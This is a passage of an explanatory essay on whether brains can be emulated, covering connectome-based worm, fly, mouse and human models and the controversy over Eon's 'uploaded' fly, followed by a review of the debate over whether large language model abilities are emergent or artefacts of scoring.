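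Some of these tests can reveal mistakes in the simulation itself. A computer advances a simulated brain in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons start to fire together when they shouldn't. Halving the steps reduces the error but typically doubles the computing, so builders have to decide how much extra computing the added accuracy justifies. Linssen and Koene assume that emulation is possible rather than trying to prove it. They consider even a large set of tests necessary but not sufficient, because people will disagree about which tests to include and what score is good enough.

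### Are brains too complex to emulate?

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think the whole project is impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), the second edition of their book, they argue for mathematical reasons that no AI could equal human intelligence. The philosopher Jonathan Simon sets out their argument about emulation in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024). Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

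1. There are complex systems that no computer model can capture well enough.
2. Our brains are systems of this kind.
3. If nobody can model our brains well enough, nobody can emulate them on a computer with the fidelity that whole brain emulation requires.
4. If nobody can emulate our brains with that fidelity, our brains are not computers.
5. Therefore, our brains are not computers.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts and their roles keep changing, energy flows in from outside, and a tiny difference now can become a large one later. An economy is complex in this sense. A jet engine isn't, even though it has thousands of parts, because engineers can predict what it will do. Complex systems are also typically non-ergodic, which means that one can't predict what a system will do by averaging over the states it could be in. Averaging works for dice, since one die rolled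 many times gives the same average as many dice rolled once. It doesn't work for a person's life, because what happens early on changes what can happen later.

In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith compare a computer model of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures the weather only partially. More computing power wouldn't help. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) explains that the argument is about whether adequate models exist, since a computer can only run the models people give it.

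Premise 1 is plausible if "well enough" means well enough to predict exactly what a system will do. For example, no one can predict whether it will rain on a particular street at three o'clock a month from now. Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only that present mathematics can't make such predictions, without ruling out that future mathematics could. But for the sake of argument, Simon accepts Premise 1 and the claim that brains are complex in the relevant sense.

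His objection is that "the fidelity that whole brain emulation requires" means one thing in premise 3 and another in premise 4. If it means predicting everything that one particular brain will do, premise 3 is true, because a tiny error in a model of Simon's brain might change what the model decides when faced with a hard choice. But premise 4 is then false, because the same is true of artificial neural networks. They run on computers, even though nobody could build a perfect copy of one without knowing its exact weights.

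If a simulation only has to produce a mind of the right kind, premise 3 fails. Meteorologists can't predict a particular hurricane's path for long, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do. Likewise, a simulated brain could be a typical human-level intelligence without predicting anyone's choices.

Simon adds the example of the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that fitted beats to a coarse grid and so couldn't reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing. The Wu-Tang Clan still made music with it, even though it didn't sound like a human drummer. A sceptic who claimed that the machine couldn't make music would have to show that what it left out was essential to music, and not only to sounding like a person.

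Landgrebe and Smith's own definitions support Simon. They call a model adequate if it meets a specified set of requirements, so whether anyone can adequately model a brain depends on what the model is for. Sandberg and Bostrom answer the worry about chaos by pointing out that the brain is noisy, so even an exact physical copy would soon behave differently from the original. If a model's errors are smaller than this noise, it behaves in a way the original might have.

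In their reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith mostly addressed a different argument that Simon had discussed, which they said wasn't theirs. They didn't mention the drum machine, but they did say that a machine can produce output that resembles a complex system's, as ChatGPT does, without being one. This is true, but it supports their argument only if intelligence requires being a complex system, which Simon asks them to show.

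They gave a better answer to Rapaport, who had accused them of demanding a perfect emulation. They denied this and said that we have no mathematical model of how even a parrot deals with a new situation, so we don't know how to emulate it to any degree of accuracy. If they are right, the problem affects any attempt to make a mind of the right kind, not just attempts to copy one exactly.

However, this answer assumes that people can build something intelligent only if they first have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Developers had no such model of how an LLM would solve a problem in mathematics, and found out only by testing that it could. Landgrebe and Smith said that ChatGPT could respond only to matters covered by its training material, but Claude found the answer to the invariant subspace problem, which no training material contained. They could still predict that machines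 won't manage everyday tasks such as looking after children in a playground. But if their general theorem about complex systems was wrong about new mathematics, it gives little reason to believe that prediction.

Simon's reply shows that a computer might have human-level intelligence without copying a human brain, and he is careful not to claim that one will.

### Are brain cells simpler than brains?

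Robin Hanson, an economist who attended the 2007 workshop, expected emulation to be easier than other kinds of AI. In Overcoming Bias' *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, he argues that people have to understand a thing well enough to build a substitute for it. Other kinds of AI need a substitute for nearly everything useful a whole brain does. Emulation needs a substitute only for what brain cells do for the brain, which is to receive signals, change their internal state and send signals out. The model can ignore most of what keeps the cell alive.

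Emulation also needs detailed scans and powerful computers, but Hanson points out that simpler cells would make both easier. He therefore thinks the comparison depends on whether brain cells are simpler to model than whole brains, and he bets that they are. The cells that first process sights and sounds seem to do fairly simple jobs, as do most cells in other organs. Whole brains do a very wide range of things, and he doubts that a simple system could do them all.

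LLMs look like strong evidence against him. They now prove theorems and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, while emulation of a mouse or human brain is still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. If the question was which approach would produce useful intelligence sooner, the answer is ordinary AI.

It's less clear that Hanson was wrong about cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, while AI companies have spent enormous sums on LLMs. LLMs also haven't shown that intelligence is simple. Their training method can be explained in a few paragraphs, but it produces a network with billions of weights that nobody fully understands. And LLMs don't yet replace a whole brain, since GPT-6 Astra still failed most of an OpenAI test of professional work.

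Hanson wrongly assumed that people would have to understand how a brain does something before they could build a substitute. Training makes that understanding unnecessary if there are enough examples of the right behaviour. LLMs also relied heavily on human brains, because they learned from text that people wrote.

Evidence about single cells is mixed. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how complicated one neuron is. They used a detailed computer model of a neuron from a rat's cortex, which divided the cell into many compartments. They fed the model many random patterns of input and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the firing from the same input, to the nearest millisecond.

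An artificial network needed five to eight layers to match a single neuron well, because a neuron does much more than one unit of such a network, which adds up its inputs and applies a fixed rule. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which make the effect of one input depend on nearby activity on the same branch. When the researchers removed these receptors from the neuron model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

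This counts against replacing each neuron with one artificial unit, but it partly supports Hanson, because the networks could stand in for a cell with thousands of synapses while ignoring nearly all of its chemistry. However, that cell was simulated, not living, and its synapses didn't learn. A substitute for a real neuron would also have to change with experience as the neuron does, and the proteins may matter for that.

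### Could only biological parts do the job?

Hanson takes for granted that one can separate what a cell does for the brain from the rest of its biology. The philosopher Rosa Cao questions this in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). Functionalists usually hold that mental states are multiply realisable, meaning that physically different things could have the same mental states. It is easy to accept that a clock could be made from different materials, because it has only one simple job. Cao argues that neurons do so many things, in such detail, that perhaps only something very like a neuron could do them all. In that case, functionalism could be true even though only biological things would have minds like ours.

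Nitric oxide shows why this might be so. Many neurons release this gas, which passes through the membranes of nearby cells and changes how they respond. It also widens blood vessels. An artificial neuron that sent only electrical signals would not release the gas, so the cells around it would start to behave differently. A complete replacement would have to both release nitric oxide and respond to it. If engineers also had to account for hormones, temperature and the growth of new branches, the device might end up close to a living cell.

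This is a serious problem for Chalmers's thought experiment, in which surgeons replace neurons one by one and nothing else changes. It is less of a problem for a simulation of a whole brain, which doesn't need real nitric oxide because the program can calculate how the gas would spread and what it would do to each cell. Searle would say the program then only describes the brain's powers, but that is his general objection to simulation and doesn't depend on how complicated neurons are.

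A functionalist can also reply that Cao's standard is too strict. No two people's neurons behave in exactly the same way, and a person's own neurons behave differently after a cup of coffee or during a fever. If having a certain belief required every cell to do exactly what it does in one brain, no two people could share a belief, and a person might lose it whenever their neurons' behavior changed. So beliefs must depend on something less detailed, which other materials might also provide.

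But the functionalist can't choose any less detailed description. A talking doll and a child both say "I'm hungry", and a description that includes only the words would imply that the doll has a mind. The right description has to include whatever difference between them gives the child a mind. To find out whether that includes nitric oxide, researchers would have to test a working model of a brain by removing the nitric oxide, or replacing it with something simpler, and seeing which abilities remain.

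## What have simulations of real brains shown?

Nobody has yet built a brain model good enough to show which biological details matter, even for a worm with 300 neurons. In a 2025 review, Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models on ten features, and none did well on all of them.

A modeller needs to know how a brain is wired and what its neurons do. To map the wiring, researchers cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. This produces a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. To record activity in a living animal, they insert electrodes into its brain or engineer its neurons to glow when active. The table shows how far this work had got by September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

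| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, about 5,000 synapses | About 150 | Crawling, and zigzagging towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, tracing unfinished | About 80,000 | Swimming to hold position in a current |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain, over 50 million synapses | Tens of thousands | Activity in feeding and grooming circuits |
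| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, 523 million synapses | About 1 million | Activity in the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, 150 million synapses | Hundreds | Brain-scan signals during a simple task |

### The worm

Nobody can yet simulate everything that the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* does, although it is about a millimetre long and researchers have had a map of its neural connections, or connectome, since 1986. John White and colleagues spent 15 years making that first map by tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens, and they had to combine slices from five different worms.

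A worm's wiring alone doesn't determine how its neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers activated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggests, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age, and it isn't clear how much this matters.

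OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, simulates a worm that crawls, but its body sends no information back to its nervous system. BAAIWorm, from 2024, includes this feedback. It simulates 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel, 96 muscles and the surrounding fluid. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical as a real one does. Its builders didn't know how strong most of the connections between neurons are, so they adjusted the strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. Real worms can learn that a smell means food, but neither model does.

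### A fly's brain made of identical neurons

The fly connectome is a much bigger achievement. AI software did most of the tracing, but people still spent 33 person-years correcting it. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used the connectome to model 127,400 neurons and the connections between them.

They treated every neuron as the same simple device, known as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Incoming signals push its voltage up or down, and the voltage then leaks back towards a resting level, like water draining from a bucket with a hole in it. If the voltage reaches a threshold before it leaks away, the neuron fires a brief pulse, or spike, to every neuron it connects to, and its voltage resets. Two equations and a rule describe neuron i:

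dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V₀)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

gᵢ → gᵢ + wⱼᵢ whenever another neuron, j, fires

- vᵢ is the neuron's voltage and V₀ is its resting level, −52 millivolts (mV). The neuron fires at −45 mV, returns to −52 mV and then can't respond for 2.2 milliseconds.
- gᵢ is the input that currently pulls the voltage away from its resting level. It fades at a rate set by τ, which is 5 milliseconds.
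- T is 20 milliseconds and sets how quickly the voltage responds to input and leaks away.
- wⱼᵢ is the effect of one spike from neuron j. It equals 0.275 mV times the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if j inhibits other neurons.

Suppose neuron j has 100 synapses onto neuron i. One spike from j adds 27.5 mV to gᵢ, but this input fades faster than the voltage can respond, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV, peaking about 9 milliseconds later. Neuron i needs a rise of 7 mV to fire, so it stays silent. If a second neuron with 100 synapses onto neuron i spiked at the same moment as j, neuron i would fire.

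Shiu and colleagues took all of these numbers from earlier research except the 0.275 mV, which they had to choose. They picked a value that made the motor neuron MN9 respond realistically. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the mouthpart that a fly extends to feed. At 0.275 mV, MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second.

They then stimulated different taste neurons in the model and recorded which other neurons fired. At 100 spikes a second, the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

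The main test compared the model with living flies. The researchers engineered flies so that light would activate a chosen type of neuron, and tried 106 types. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 wouldn't, but 4 did.

Some of the successful predictions were surprising. In the model, a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppressed MN9, although researchers had thought these neurons helped to attract flies to low levels of salt. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often for weak sugar but still did so for strong sugar, as the model had predicted. The model also predicted that one group of antennal neurons would not strongly activate a neuron that triggers grooming, despite having 78 synapses directly onto it. Recordings from flies matched this prediction.

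Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were correct. This makes the model look slightly better than it is, because most of the 106 types of neuron tested in one experiment have no effect on the proboscis. Always predicting "no movement" would have been correct for 87% of them. Without that experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%.

Some of the model's mistakes probably come from its simplifications. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. A neuron that works by quietening others may therefore have no effect in the model, which probably explains why the model was wrong about a neuron called Phantom. It was also wrong about one called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, a class of signalling chemicals that the model leaves out. The researchers also had to assume that the neurotransmitter glutamate always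 inhibits neurons. When they assumed the opposite, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

This is good evidence that some of a fly's abilities depend mostly on its wiring, and that a model can predict them while leaving out nearly all the chemistry inside the neurons. But feeding and grooming are favourable cases, since the signals take fairly direct routes from sense organs to muscles. The model can't learn, so it can't show whether wiring would be enough for a fly to remember a smell. It also has no body, and its output is a list of how often each neuron fires.

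### The "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. The company had connected Shiu and colleagues' model and a separate model of the fly's visual system to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body that other researchers had developed. Philip Shiu was by then Eon's head of engineering, and he also co-wrote the 2025 review by Zanichelli and colleagues.

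On 8 March, Eon's chief executive called the simulated fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" (Andregg, 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*). The 91% appears to come from the 2024 study, which tested a model's predictions about circuits. That model had no body, so the figure doesn't measure how accurately the simulated fly behaves. Human Progress' *the first multi behavior brain upload* gives the 2024 model's accuracy as 95%. That may refer to the experiment in which the model was right about 101 of 106 types of neuron.

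Andregg acknowledged that nobody had scanned the fly's body, so Eon couldn't trace which motor neurons controlled which muscles, and that the simulated fly couldn't form long-term memories. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described it as "still very much a work-in-progress".

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body model already contained routines for walking and grooming, and that the brain model only switched them on and off. Such a body can turn almost any signal, even random numbers, into something that looks like a fly's behaviour.

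The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* instead reports that Eon produced the walking with deep reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts an artificial neural network by trial and error to earn more reward. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* contrasts Eon's approach with projects that rely on reinforcement learning. Eon hadn't published enough detail to settle the matter when The Transmitter's article appeared. In both of the critics' accounts, though, the fly's connectome didn't compute the leg movements.

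The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might have produced a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, saying that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bingni Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, had started testing this kind of model a few months earlier. Her team posted the results online about two weeks after Eon's announcement, and the journal eLife published them with reviews in August. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained the combination to walk.

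1. The fly's body had 148 sensors that reported the angles and movements of its body and legs. The researchers connected these at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, ignoring what each neuron normally senses.
2. The signals passed through a model of the worm's 302 neurons, with connection strengths based on the number of synapses. The researchers didn't train this part.
3. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 motors in the fly's legs. Deep reinforcement learning trained this network to imitate the recorded leg movements of real flies.

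The model of a worm's nervous system controlling a fly's body walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than a worm has neurons. Brunton and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about either animal from the model, because all the learning took place in the trained network.

To see why a lifelike walk is weak evidence, we can compare how likely it is with a faithful brain model and with an unfaithful one. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

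P(realistic walking | faithful model) / P(realistic walking | unfaithful model)

If training rewards realistic walking and the trained network is flexible enough, both probabilities may be close to 1. Their ratio is then also close to 1, so seeing the fly walk should hardly change anyone's opinion of the brain model.

eLife's editors judged the evidence for this basic point to be solid, but the reviewers wanted more. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, and one reviewer asked them to test this, which they hadn't done. Another pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically, so their wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. If so, the worm's connectome did contribute something, but the model was still not a faithful copy of a fly. The first reviewer added that imitating a short stretch of walking may be quite a simple task, so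 success might not be very interesting even in a model built entirely from biological data.

The 2024 fly study avoids most of these problems. Shiu and colleagues compared the real wiring with shuffled wiring, and made predictions about particular neurons' effects that they could then check in living flies. The Carboncopies Foundation recommends also checking whether the neurons in a model fire in the same patterns as those in a fly, including when the fly isn't performing a task. For example, a fly's brain keeps track of which way the animal is facing, and an emulation should contain the same internal compass.

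### Mice and people

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. No current method can record all of a mouse's neurons at once, because light scatters too much to reveal single cells deep in the brain. In one project, researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the wiring of the cubic millimetre containing them, about 0.2% of the brain. Software traced the 120,000 neurons there, but by January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals between them.

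Models of the mouse brain cover small regions, so they don't reproduce the behaviour of a whole animal. The Allen Institute in Seattle modelled about 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex in detail and surrounded them with 179,000 simpler ones. The model responded to moving stripes much as real neurons do. A later study found that the model's electrical currents didn't match recordings, and improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other brain areas.

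A different kind of model, from 2025, is an artificial neural network trained on recordings from mice watching videos. It contains no map of the brain's wiring, but it could predict how neurons would respond to new videos. This is a behavioural simulation of the neurons, not an emulation. It may be very useful to neuroscientists, but it shows again that accurate output doesn't require the brain's own causal steps.

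The mapped cubic millimetre of human brain is roughly a millionth of the whole. Researchers have nevertheless simulated networks as large as a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on more than 14,000 graphics processors and was at least 65 times slower than a real brain. Nobody knows the actual connections, so the developers used brain scans to estimate how strongly each small region connects to the others. They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled scans of people looking at pictures.

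After further training, the model predicted these people's ratings of the pictures' emotional content with a correlation of 0.655, which accounts for about 43% of the variation in the ratings. But each point in a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, and many different networks could produce the same average. So a simulation can have the right number of neurons and fit the scans well without being much like anyone's brain.

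### The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate brains in biological detail, beginning with a rat's. In a 2009 talk he said it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, and simulating the human brain was one of its main aims. Markram was among its leaders, and its planned budget was about a billion euros.

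In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's narrow approach and its management. The project then changed its leadership and put less emphasis on simulating a whole brain. When it ended in 2023, it had produced detailed brain atlases and computing tools that other researchers use, but it had not produced a simulated human brain.

Blue Brain's most important recent model, from 2024, covers part of a rat's cortex and has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Each neuron has a realistic shape and its own ion channels. The model reproduced several laboratory results, including the cortex's activity at rest and, to within milliseconds, its response when something moves the rat's whiskers. It didn't reproduce any behaviour. The whisker test was an odd choice because the modelled part of the cortex doesn't specialise in whiskers.

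The model's main weakness is its wiring. When the project began, no large connectomes existed, so the researchers placed copies of known neurons in a virtual block of cortex, connected them wherever their branches came close, and removed connections until the density looked right. The result is one possible rat cortex rather than a map of a real one. Eve Marder's research on small circuits shows that very different combinations of connection strengths and ion channels can produce almost the same activity, so a model may match recordings even if its underlying details are wrong.

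One reviewer of the digital sphinx study refers to "the failed Blue Brain mega-project". That description is fair by the standard of Markram's prediction, but harsh on the project as an attempt to combine scattered data about one piece of cortex, since later modellers have built on its methods. The project shows that adding biological detail doesn't by itself make a model more faithful, because someone has to measure the details first.

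### Does intelligence need a faithful copy?

Nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation needs, and Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle the question. They recommend starting with worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, and measuring the wiring, activity and chemistry of the same individual animals. Results from the worm and the fly already suggest that the answer will vary, since wiring predicts a good deal about how a fly feeds but predicts poorly how signals travel in a worm.

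On any definition of intelligence based on learning and solving problems, a machine does not appear to need a faithful copy of a brain to be intelligent. The most faithful brain models make a worm zigzag or predict when a fly will extend its proboscis. LLMs, which contain no connectome and no spiking neurons, have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

Someone could still hold that real understanding, or a mind like ours, requires the brain's own causal steps. Brain simulations don't support this view, and they don't refute it either, because nobody has emulated a mammal's brain and compared it with an LLM. The simulations' modest results also don't show that emulation can't produce intelligence, since modellers have never had the data to try it properly with anything larger than a fly.

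The digital sphinx also suggests caution about LLMs. A worm's connectome produced a fly's walk after training on the leg movements of flies, and an LLM trained on human writing might likewise produce human-sounding answers through processes quite unlike a person's. This doubt applies less to new proofs, because there was no earlier proof to imitate.

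## Are the abilities of large language models emergent, and does it matter?

Nobody programs an LLM with rules for adding numbers or translating Persian. Developers train it to predict text, and it turns out to be able to do such things. People often say that these abilities "emerge", and some take this as a sign that the model has become intelligent. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by the word, which has at least three common meanings:

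- An ability is emergent if it appears suddenly as models get larger.
- An ability is emergent if the model has it although nobody trained the model for it.
- A property of a system is emergent if one can describe and predict it without tracking the system's parts.

CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* explains that the idea of emergence comes from the study of complex systems, and that a related but distinct definition has become common for LLMs. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) mentions another definition, which counts any property a model learned from its pretraining data as emergent. That would include almost everything a base model can do.

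Something can be emergent in one of these senses but not in another. A combination lock opens suddenly when someone enters the last digit, but it does only what its designer intended. Engineers can predict the pressure of water in a pipe without tracking molecules, and that pressure need not change suddenly. "Not trained for" is hard to apply to LLMs, because their training text contains many worked sums, and a model that is penalized for continuing "345 + 678 =" wrongly is, in a sense, being trained to add.

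### More is different

The physicist Philip Anderson made the complex-systems idea famous in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the basic laws of physics, but denied that we could work out the rest of the world from those laws. Large collections of particles have properties that need concepts and laws of their own.

Coarse-graining means replacing many detailed variables with a few that still predict what a system does. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, illustrate it with fluids. A glass of water contains about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules. Predicting the water's movement from its molecules would require the position and momentum of each, or about 5 × 10²⁵ numbers. Someone designing a pipe instead uses a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and mass.

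Let Xₜ be the state of every molecule at time t, and Mₜ the bulk quantities. Ideally,

P(Mₜ₊₁ | Mₜ, Xₜ) = P(Mₜ₊₁ | Mₜ)

So if we know the bulk quantities now, finding out where each molecule is wouldn't help us predict the bulk quantities a moment later. In this sense, the bulk quantities "screen off" the molecules. Real fluids satisfy the equation only approximately, but the approximation is good enough for plumbing.

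Philosophers also distinguish weak emergence from strong emergence. A weakly emergent property follows from the parts and their arrangement, even if people can't work it out in practice, while a strongly emergent property doesn't follow from them at all. The philosopher C. D. Broad defended strong emergence in 1925. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes his view that nobody could deduce such a property, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes.

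An LLM's abilities are at most weakly emergent, like water pressure. Anyone with the weights and enough time could work out the model's next-token probabilities by hand. So calling an ability emergent doesn't mean that the model contains anything beyond its arithmetic.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Much of the debate about LLMs began with Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and gathered dozens of examples from several families of models. On tasks such as unscrambling the letters in a word or answering questions in Persian, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better.

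Three-digit addition is the best-known example of an emergent ability. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of these sums right. A version with 13 billion weights got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Overall performance improved much more smoothly. The paper compares this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day.

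Such jumps matter in practice because a developer might not know what the next model will be able to do, including anything dangerous. They are also a reason to be careful about saying what LLMs will never do. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion weights and no major change of design, beat chance on the same test.

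Wei and colleagues didn't think each ability has a fixed threshold of model size. A version of PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and another model with 137 billion weights had not. Better training data may have been one reason.

### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Many tests give a mark only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each right with probability p, independently of the others, then

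P(whole answer right) ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% | 0.1 |

When the chance of getting each token right rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the score for whole answers goes up more than fivefold. Someone who saw only that score might think the model had suddenly learned the task, although it was already getting most tokens right.

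The same reasoning makes the jump in GPT-3's addition scores look less dramatic. If every answer has three digits and errors are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. The largest model also had 13 times as many weights as the next largest, so even steady improvement would have looked sudden.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted the wrong tokens instead of marking whole answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent depended on one of two all-or-nothing scoring methods. They also created "emergent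 abilities" in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

They noted that LLMs might still have emergent abilities. But Schaeffer went a little further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, saying there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His results aren't evidence either way. A fluid has properties that no single molecule has, whether they appear gradually or suddenly, and a smooth curve of test scores doesn't show how a network is organised internally.

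Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and found it incomplete, because they had also seen jumps on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to produce a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues can reply that multiple-choice marks are also all-or-nothing, since the probability a model gives the right option can rise steadily without changing the mark until it exceeds the probability of every other option. When they scored this probability directly, the jumps disappeared for one family of models.

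Other critics question whether partial credit measures the right thing. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 may get only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. They also note that a few tasks show jumps even with partial credit, and that a study by Du and colleagues found jumps on two exam-style tests with continuous scores.

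The better measure depends on its purpose. Partial credit is more informative for forecasting how models will improve, because it shows progress that whole-answer scores miss. But someone who uses a model to work out a drug dose needs every digit to be right, so for that person the jump from 11% to 90% is real.

### What newer experiments found

Scoring can't explain every jump, because some remain under a continuous measure. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Gu and colleagues, who trained models on ordinary web text mixed with made-up biographies. A model learned the biographies only when they made up more than a certain proportion of the text. Below that proportion it memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The change was sharp even in the training penalty, which is continuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based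 Language Models* (2025) also reports several continuous measures jumping at the same time.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest why both sides found support. Researchers usually train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small ones, each from a different random start. The models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers of 40. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that did the longer sums well and one that did them badly, with few in between. At larger sizes, more of the models were in the successful group.

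If a fraction q of models succeed with average score s, and the rest fail with average score f, the overall average is

average = q × s + (1 − q) × f

Suppose successful models score 90% and failed ones 5%. If the chance of success, q, rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 across three increasing model sizes, the average score rises steadily from 22% to 47.5% to 73%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size may well see scores of 5%, 5% and 90%. The jump between the last two models is real, even though the chance of success rises gradually.

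The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, so the scoring hadn't created them. Successful models first appeared at three layers, so there was also a true minimum size. The researchers couldn't afford hundreds of full training runs for real LLMs, so they took a model with half a billion weights and, 80 times, reset its last part and retrained it on a mixture that included exam questions. The results again fell into two groups, but these differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format, which is a modest ability.

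Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside small language models for the cause of emergent abilities. They used copies saved at different stages of training, with ten training runs from different random starts for each model size. Simple abilities, such as continuing a repeated sequence, appeared abruptly and at different times in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models. At about the same time, some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, stopped spreading their attention evenly and began to pick out the relevant earlier tokens.

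To test whether this change caused the ability, the researchers took a copy of the model from just before the ability appeared and forced 16 of its heads to use the attention patterns from just afterwards. This restored most of the missing performance. The result is much better evidence than a graph of test scores, though it comes from small models and simple tasks.

According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang examined 1,186 finished models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp jump on any test. This seems to conflict with the results above, but if models acquire an ability at different sizes, an average over thousands of them will be smooth even if each one acquired it abruptly.

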